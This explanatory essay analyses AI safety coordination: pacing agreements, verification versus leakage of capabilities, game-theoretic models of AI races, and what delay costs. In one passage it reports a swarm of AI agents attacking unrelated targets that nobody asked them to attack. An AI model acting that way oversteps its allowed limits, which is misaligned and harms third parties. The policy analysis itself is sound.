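# AI safety coordination versus speed, and transparency versus the leakage of capabilities

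## What are the two trade-offs, and how are they connected?

AI safety coordination is any arrangement in which several companies or states that develop AI accept common safety rules or limits, voluntary or binding. It involves a trade-off between safety and speed, because safety rules can slow development and so delay any benefits of the technology. It also involves a trade-off between transparency and the leakage of capabilities, because outsiders can check whether a developer keeps the rules only by looking at its work, which may give them secrets that a competitor, a thief or a hostile government could use. Both trade-offs became pressing in the summer of 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support tools for slowing automated AI development.

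Suppose companies A and B are both frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Each plans to train a much larger model next year, and its directors are uneasy about that. Both would agree to do no training run above a certain size until outside testers have finished with the present models, but each will keep to this limit only if the other does. So each must show the other, or an inspector both accept, that it is complying.

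The case is plausible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A and B have pacing in mind, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. By Anthropic's account, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is roughly an eightfold increase each year, up from a little over threefold. An agreement could therefore slow progress to the older rate and still leave models improving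 very fast.

Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement, which includes judging whether the evidence is good enough. Monitoring is narrower and covers only gathering the information. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party trying to show its compliance the Prover and the party judging it the Verifier. A and B would each have to fill both roles.

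The limit applies to compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a model (the word can also mean the chips that supply it). A could show that it is complying by letting an inspector check what its chips are doing. Suppose that A owns 100,000 chips, and that the forbidden run would use 20,000 of them for three months. If the inspector can account for 90,000 chips, A has 10,000 left, and the same run would take at least six months on those. Harack and colleagues make the general point that chips are finite, so every chip accounted for leaves less room for hidden work. This reasoning fails if A has chips that the inspector doesn't know about. A could also split one large run into a thousand small jobs, so the inspector has to sample small jobs too.

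By now the inspector knows how A divides its hardware between research and customers and which experiments its staff think are worth the money, and he may have seen some of the training code. B only needed to know whether any run went over the limit. If the rest reaches B, that is capability leakage, which means the passing of model weights, methods, dangerous knowledge or strategic information to parties not meant to have it.

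### What makes something a trade-off

A trade-off here is a limit on how much of two goods people can have at once with their current methods. Better methods can shift the limit.

Code review at Anthropic is a small example. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the real gain in productivity. Human reviewers could not keep up, so relying on them alone meant either reading changes less carefully or working more slowly. The company now has an AI model read proposed changes too. When its staff looked back at past incidents on its public website, they found that AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The extra checking adds little delay, which eases the trade-off but does not remove it, since about two thirds of those bugs would still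 have got through.

Transparency works the same way. Harack and colleagues observe that a check that showed compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off. An example would be a sealed meter in A's data centre that showed B only that A was under the limit. B would need good reason to believe the meter, and most of the difficulty is in providing that reason.

Safety work can also make the product better, in which case nobody gives anything up. Somebody who hires an AI agent to repair software does not want it to break into a stranger's servers in the process. Amodei discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. A developer that trains such behaviour out of its models has a product that is safer and easier to sell. Amodei calls this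 kind of competition a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to start one since its founding.

Such work should not be counted as a sacrifice for safety, but not all safety work is like this, and Amodei no longer thinks competition over safety is enough. His essay asks the whole industry to slow down because, he argues, capabilities are growing faster than the ability to understand and control them. The trade-off begins when further safety work takes time that no customer will pay for, such as when a company holds back a finished model for months to look for a fault that nobody has yet seen.

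### Speed of what?

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing at least four things: the growth of frontier capability, the release of products, the spread of use, and the arrival of scientific benefits. One of these can slow without the others more often than the phrase suggests.

A and B are considering a limit on the growth of frontier capability, meaning how quickly the best models improve. Both companies could still sell the models they already have. A rule that only delayed releases would do nearly the reverse. Customers would have to wait for a new model, but its developer could keep using it in-house, and developers now use their models to help build the next ones. This is why it matters that *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by when AIs above a specified capability level "are developed", which includes models that are never released.

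Anthropic expects that even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, major changes would follow as people and firms adopted existing models. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. The people defending that software are now limited by the time it takes to patch vulnerabilities rather than by their ability to find them. A better model would at first mostly add to their backlog, so in this case a pause in frontier development would have hurt the defenders less than one might think, at least until patching caught up.

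Scientific benefits arrive more slowly still because speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for trials, AI that made discovery ten times faster would reduce the total only to 8.2 years. According to Anthropic's essay, more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Where trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in frontier models should therefore delay the benefit by less than a year. Mathematics requires no trials, so the same delay would hold back the benefit by almost a full year. Anyone estimating the losses from slower development has to decide which of these cases is typical, and the answer will differ by field.

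### What there is to leak

AI models are built from data, algorithms and compute. The chips that supply compute are bulky and hard to conceal, so most of what leaks is information.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models with the same resources, and some are short enough for a visitor to memorize. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It requires only access to enough of those outputs, so a developer that shuts out every inspector can still leak capabilities through its own product.

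AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both valuable civilian uses and dangerous ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. Dual use also makes inspection harder, because inspectors cannot examine the dangerous activity without seeing the civilian activity alongside it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which faced this problem before AI did, has no formal verification protocol. Harack and colleagues say one main reason is that effective checks would have required gathering information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

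Leakage can also be an argument for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. On this view, a leader that slows down also slows its followers. This argument holds only to the extent that the followers depend on the leader, because a rival with strong methods of its own would catch up.

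### Disclosure to whom?

How much a disclosure gives away depends on whether it goes to the public, a regulator or evaluator, or a rival state.

In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR a private version of its own risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rival developers can read anything that is made public, so on that reasoning the public version had to contain the least detail.

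METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot rederive this judgement from the evidence. They can still learn how large the gap in the evidence is, because METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. That is much better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR.

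Amodei proposes making such access permanent through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. He calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable. It would help satisfy people who trust the evaluator, but the Chinese government has no particular reason to trust an American evaluator's findings about an American company, and would presumably want to send its own inspectors.

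At that point even routine facts, such as where chips are kept, become sensitive. An agreement about chips is much easier to check if inspectors can visit each data centre and confirm that the chips are where the owner said they were. A civilian company may tolerate this. But an enemy could use a list of those locations to choose targets, and Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces which regard the chips as part of their strength will not want a rival to know where they all are.

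### How one trade-off leads to the other

A and B both want to slow down, but neither will do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the American industry as being in the same position in July 2026. A and B therefore each need either to trust the other to slow down or to check that it has. Trust is risky because, as Anthropic remarks, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and whoever continues while the others pause could gain the lead.

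The parties to a slowdown must therefore check on each other, which requires disclosure. Between states, that disclosure may have to be very broad. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors to monitor whole laboratories, because the United States and China could not agree to a slowdown without knowing what research was going on in each other's laboratories.

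Suppose that the mutual limit is worth 10 to each company compared with racing, in which each develops as fast as possible because the other is doing so or may be. Suppose also that each expects to lose 12 from what the other would learn through inspection. Both will refuse the agreement, although both want it and neither has cheated or denied the danger, because the only check they could believe would harm them more than the agreement would benefit them. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, and political scientists have modelled it formally for arms control.

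A lighter inspection would leak less, perhaps reducing the loss from 12 to 6, but it would also catch less cheating. If it catches too little, A stops believing B and the limit is worth nothing to either of them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to deter cheating and leaks little enough for both sides to tolerate. For some technologies and some pairs of rivals, there may be no such level. But if B's spies have already learned everything an inspector would find, A loses nothing by letting the inspector in.

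Such a deal faces obstacles besides the fear of leakage. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might stop willing companies from making one. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A company that slows down alone avoids these problems because it needs no proof or consent from others. But Anthropic, which could pause alone at any time, thinks a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change who the front-runner is.

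## Why do developers race when they would prefer to go slower?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of this problem, which give different answers. In some models, a company that slows down alone lets a rival win. In others, the companies could both slow down without a treaty, and they race only because each expects the other to.

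### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

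Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, the range over which capabilities vary. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so each unit of safety it cuts brings a benefit of se/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut makes its AI less safe. The benefit and the harm balance at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

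With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of their races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose total safety, but five still run a 60% risk. If two teams with maximum enmity both chose total safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But either could then gain by cutting its precautions slightly, and the other would have to follow.

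Close competition makes this worse. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e). At maximum enmity, a leader 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are also usually more dangerous when a slightly better technology makes victory much more likely.

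Neither result always holds. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others. A close race can also be safer than an unequal one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In this model, a laggard may gamble on an immature version if it hates losing and that version has a decent chance of working. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and would take less risk.

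### Racing towards a loss

Armstrong and colleagues assume that building the AI never leaves the winner worse off than building nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops this assumption. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

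Firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building AGI is then worth −25 to the firm that does it. But if a firm drops out while a rival carries on, it still has an even chance of losing 150 and no chance of gaining 100, so dropping out is worth −75. The firm therefore stays in the race, although every firm would be better off at 0 if none raced. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms would still race "because other firms are racing", since a catastrophe would reach them whether they took part or not. This means an executive can sincerely warn about AGI while spending billions on it.

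In this model, giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below it the firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less dangerous. A compute cap on a small number of firms could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

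The model also implies that if a single firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being cautious. This is more optimistic than Anthropic's view that a lone pause would mainly change who the front-runner is. But the commitment has to be convincing, since rivals would have little reason to slow down if the firm could quietly abandon it.

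In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even a much worse catastrophe would not deter developers from racing. In the model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The leader pays for the investment and takes most of the prize, while the follower gets a small share. A catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. When a player compares going first with going second, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out.

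*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives formulas for Tan's model that show when players race towards an expected loss. Suppose the investment costs 10, the chance of safe deployment is 80%, the follower's share of the prize is 10%, and a catastrophe causes each player a loss of 100. A player then prefers to go first once the prize is worth 15.6, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the prize is worth 41.7. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because both players race there despite expecting to lose. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the region grows, because the first threshold stays at 15.6 while the second rises to about 292. If the catastrophe loss is still 100 but the follower receives 40% of the prize, both thresholds are 62.5 and the region disappears.

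The cost of catastrophe cancels out only if the catastrophe is just as likely when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different result in 2025 by letting the players choose before the race began. In their model, mutual restraint was stable once the cost of misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also presents a model in which two states choose between racing and pausing, with cost thresholds at which a pause serves their own interest. The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint can bring about the other's. If it can, a worse disaster is a reason for restraint. Otherwise, as Tan says, the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

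### When companies can pace without a treaty

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies, A and B, that can respond to each other's actions. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below this safety line. Above the line, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can strike at any moment. The hazard λ, the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as the distance above the line grows. The companies pace by moving along the line at speed g.

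A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

The simplest case is a hazard λ that is constant everywhere above the line. If both companies start on the line and pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit flow. If both race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but a disaster may end them, so each company is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit flow. With r = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 5 times current profit flow. Racing is worth 6.7 times if λ is 0.05 but only 4 times if λ is 0.15, and the two are equal at λ = 0.1.

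This calculation compares two joint outcomes. It is not itself the test for an equilibrium, because neither company can choose for both. The test is whether one company could gain by changing its own strategy while the other kept to its strategy, and for that α and β are needed separately. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2, with λ at 0.15. If each company had to choose one speed and keep it for ever, the same profit formula would give A these values:

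| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5 | 2.2 |
| A races | 6.7 | 4 |

With speeds fixed, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 5. But the companies in the model can change speed. If A starts racing, B sees it and speeds up too, so A ends up with about 4 instead of 6.7 and would have done better to keep pacing. Pacing can therefore last without a treaty. Unfortunately, so can racing, because if B is going to race whatever happens, A gets 4 by racing and 2.2 by pacing.

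Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each company's strategy depends only on the present capabilities and safety level, and neither could gain by changing its strategy from any starting point. They find three regions, divided by two cutoffs:

- When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and no equilibrium has the companies pacing for ever from a tie on the safety line.
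- When it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. (If the hazard varies with distance from the line, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the line worth the same.) The lower cutoff equals the break-even point because a company that breaks away can always get at least what it would get from a joint race. Comparing 5 with 4 therefore shows that pacing is possible at λ = 0.15, but not whether racing is also possible, which depends on the upper cutoff.

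A company that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows at the same time, it gets (1 − g)β of this back, because the rival's progress no longer hurts it as much. A company therefore loses less profit growth by slowing together with its rival than by slowing alone, and the middle region between the cutoffs is exactly as wide as the difference, (1 − g)β. The more each company's progress hurts the other, the wider the region in which both race even though both would rather pace.

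Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit the middle region. At λ = 0.15, each company would prefer to slow down if the other did, but would refuse to do so alone. The loss from slowing alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a slight lead paces until its rival catches up and then returns to racing. This strategy is worth 0.3396 per unit of the company's initial profit flow, about 1.5% less than racing from the start (0.3448).

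Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and a hazard of 0.15 rules out racing. Greater patience can also favour pacing when the hazard rises with distance from the line, because patient companies care more about the high risks late in a race. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed.

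Whether companies will pace also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. If they are above the line, they must pause until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. With g back at 0.5, λ at 0.15 and all rates per year, two tied companies would accept a wait of up to about one year. If the wait were longer, both would rather keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace had they started on the line. In this model, delaying an agreement can therefore make both companies unwilling to accept it.

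Companies may also race because they don't trust each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can't start again and each company suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. In one case they consider, two rational companies would both stop immediately if each were sure the other wasn't that type. When trust is low, every equilibrium in this case is a race that is certain to end in disaster, even though both companies are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, they are very unlikely to race for ever.

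### Why a company might want to be regulated

In the middle region, a rule that made both A and B pace would raise the value of each from 4 to 5, so both should welcome it even if they care only about profit. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. When employees of competing companies jointly asked Washington to support tools for pacing, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that their agreement was striking because the industry has "many bitter rivalries". If this argument is right, the rivalry helps explain the agreement, because a company without rivals could slow down on its own.

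At λ = 0.05, however, the same rule would reduce each company's value from 6.7 to 5, so a company that cared only about profit would oppose it. At λ = 0.15, a rule that bound A but left B free to race would leave A with 2.2, which is worse than no rule. So American companies that fear Chinese competitors would have less reason to want a purely American law. Some critics also suspect that pacing rules would mainly protect incumbents.

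### Spending safety on speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when safety research raises g, companies that pace can move faster without extra risk. They use the whole improvement to go faster, which does no harm because the model assumes that the safety line is perfectly safe. Without that assumption, there is a danger of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, people who wear seat belts may drive a little faster.

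Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show how this could happen in an arms race. Each state learns more about the technology over time, and at any point it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and deploying the better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, the states can sustain a cautious equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states deploy their most powerful versions if it catches up. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

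Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is now safer, but the states respond by deploying it at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. Bitter rivals face more danger overall, but safety research is more likely to help them, because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

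Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase risk in practice. In that model, risk increases only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for a milder effect, in which risk compensation offsets only part of the improvement. This seems much more plausible. If a developer is holding a model back because it is dangerous, a safety advance may lead it to release the model, which offsets some of the gain. If the developer was already pushing performance as far as it could, it cannot respond to the advance by pushing further, so the risk falls by the full amount.

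### How far the assumptions hold

All these results depend on simplifications, including that there are only two frontier developers. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for why rational companies eventually stop extends to any number of companies if they observe each other perfectly. But it is harder to trust several rivals than one. If A is 90% sure of each of four rivals, and its doubts about them are independent, it is only 66% sure of all four. One company that carries on is enough to keep pushing the frontier into danger. On the other hand, some companies may not want to lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can also make them deploy too early.

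The assumption of a shared disaster is more troubling, because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond only to disasters that end their own profits. If the hazard is 0.15 but half of all disasters harm the public and leave both companies in business, the companies act as if the hazard were 0.075. That is below the lower cutoff, so pacing collapses even though the danger to everyone else is unchanged. Legal liability could correct this by making developers pay for harm to others. Tan favours liability for the related reason that a cost that falls only on the developer that caused the disaster does not cancel out. Fudenberg and Koh also note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about losses to society.

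Pacing also requires each company to see what the other is doing. B's threat to speed up in response does little to deter A if B learns of A's progress only when A releases a product. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

The least realistic assumption may be that everyone knows the risk. No one can measure λ for frontier AI or say exactly where the safety line is, and the people running AI companies disagree about both. If A thinks the hazard is 0.05, it will race even if B paces. B, which thinks the hazard is 0.15, will then race too, because racing is worth 4 to it and pacing alone is worth only 2.2. An honest sceptic about AI risk has the same effect on B as the irrational type in *Racing to Ruin*, and a treaty that relies on mutual fear will not persuade the sceptic to join.

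Even when people know the risk, they may not respond to it as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

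The researchers predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

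The experiment gives some support to the idea that racers pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger. But its players were volunteers in a short game, not AI companies, and each player's risk was private, so it did not test how people treat a shared disaster. If companies do behave like the players, better evidence that AI is dangerous may slow them down less than good evidence that their rivals have slowed down.

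## What does slower development cost?

The biggest loss from slower development may be delayed medical progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Delay would also reduce income. If AI added 1.8 percentage points to yearly economic growth, starting a year later would leave output about 1.8% lower in every later year. Network defenders and AI safety researchers would have to work with weaker tools in the meantime.

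In return, delay buys time to make the technology safer, which is worth something only if people use the time well.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of bringing enormous benefits and a 10% chance of ending everything. Launching it now has an expected value of 90% of the full benefit. If people discount the future at 2% a year, the same benefit a year later is worth about 0.98 times as much. Waiting a year is then better only if it raises the chance of success above 0.9/0.98, or 91.8%, which means cutting the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.8 percentage points. At a discount rate of 5%, the cut must be more than about 4.6 points.

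To be worthwhile, a year's delay must lower the chance of catastrophe by at least (e^r − 1)(1 − p), where r is the annual discount rate and p is the chance of catastrophe without the delay. At a 2% discount rate, the delay must remove about 1.8 percentage points of a 10% risk, or nearly a fifth of it, but only about one point of a 50% risk, or a fiftieth. People may therefore favor different paces of development because their estimates of p differ.

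This calculation wrongly treats the year of waiting as worthless. If life after a successful launch would be only twice as good as life now, the required cut at a 2% discount rate falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. But any danger people face while waiting, such as war or a pandemic, raises the required cut.

### How much safety can a year buy?

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the consequences of one set of guesses, mostly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developers take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, they run a 75% risk of losing control of AI on the way. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing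 at its usual level, would cut this risk to 40%. Under these assumptions, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk.

Under Gan's main policy, a developer spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, the developer then has four times as much, so it can do the research it had originally planned with an eighth of its compute instead of half and keep using the rest for safety. This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central guess. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the central guess, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves an 8% risk, and customers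 lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

A fall in risk from 75% to 8% easily passes the break-even test, but many people would reject the 75% starting risk. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. With a 10% starting risk and Gan's other assumptions, a 12-month pause would break even at a 2% discount rate if safety research were a little under a quarter as productive as Gan guesses, and at a 5% rate if it were about two-thirds as productive.

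Later years of delay reduce risk by less than earlier ones. In a related model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the risk is 6.7% after a mutual pause of 24 months and 2.3% after one of 36 months. If the third year of pausing delays the benefits by a year, it must cut the risk by 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile at a 2% discount rate, and by 4.8 points at 5%. In the model it cuts the risk by 4.4 points, so it is worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

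How a developer slows down also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a limit on research spending instead of a pause. In this model, a one-year delay reduces the risk only from 75% to 47%, and reducing it to 6% takes a 51-month delay.

Slowing down can even raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. Slower development does not change the danger of each move, but it means people operate each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research enough to cause a year's delay raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points.

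### If safety depends on having the real system

Some safety research may be impossible until the dangerous system exists. If that is true of all safety research, a year's pause before anyone has built the system leaves the 10% risk at 10% and wastes the year.

Until researchers have the system, they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He often favors developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for a few months to a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the work that leads to the system so that this rapid progress starts sooner.

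Gan's calculations give less support to waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning, because early knowledge protects every later model. If half of that knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time moves to just after month nine, but the later pause lowers the risk only slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

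A late pause is also easy to mistime. In Gan's scenario, AI passes through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, so a government that planned to stop at the right moment could stop a few weeks too late.

### If people alive today come first

Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and about 1,400 if it works and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

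This compares launching now with never launching, but the decision is usually whether to wait. When Bostrom assumes that waiting reduces the risk, he finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, and often zero if the risk starts low. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it is very slow, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved.

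Bostrom's model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Without discounting, a year's delay must therefore cut a 10% risk by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. But the world's actual death rate is only about 0.75% a year (170,000 deaths a day), because most people are young enough to have decades left. At that rate, the required cut is about 0.6 points. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes a one-year delay look more than three times as harmful as it would be at the actual death rate.

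The answer also varies from person to person. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, though they may not agree. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, mentions being 58 and calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

A deeper objection to the 97% figure is that the calculation doesn't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse the second. Many people also think that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because it prevents all future generations. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, so his paper doesn't settle what would be best overall.

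### How much risk is growth worth?

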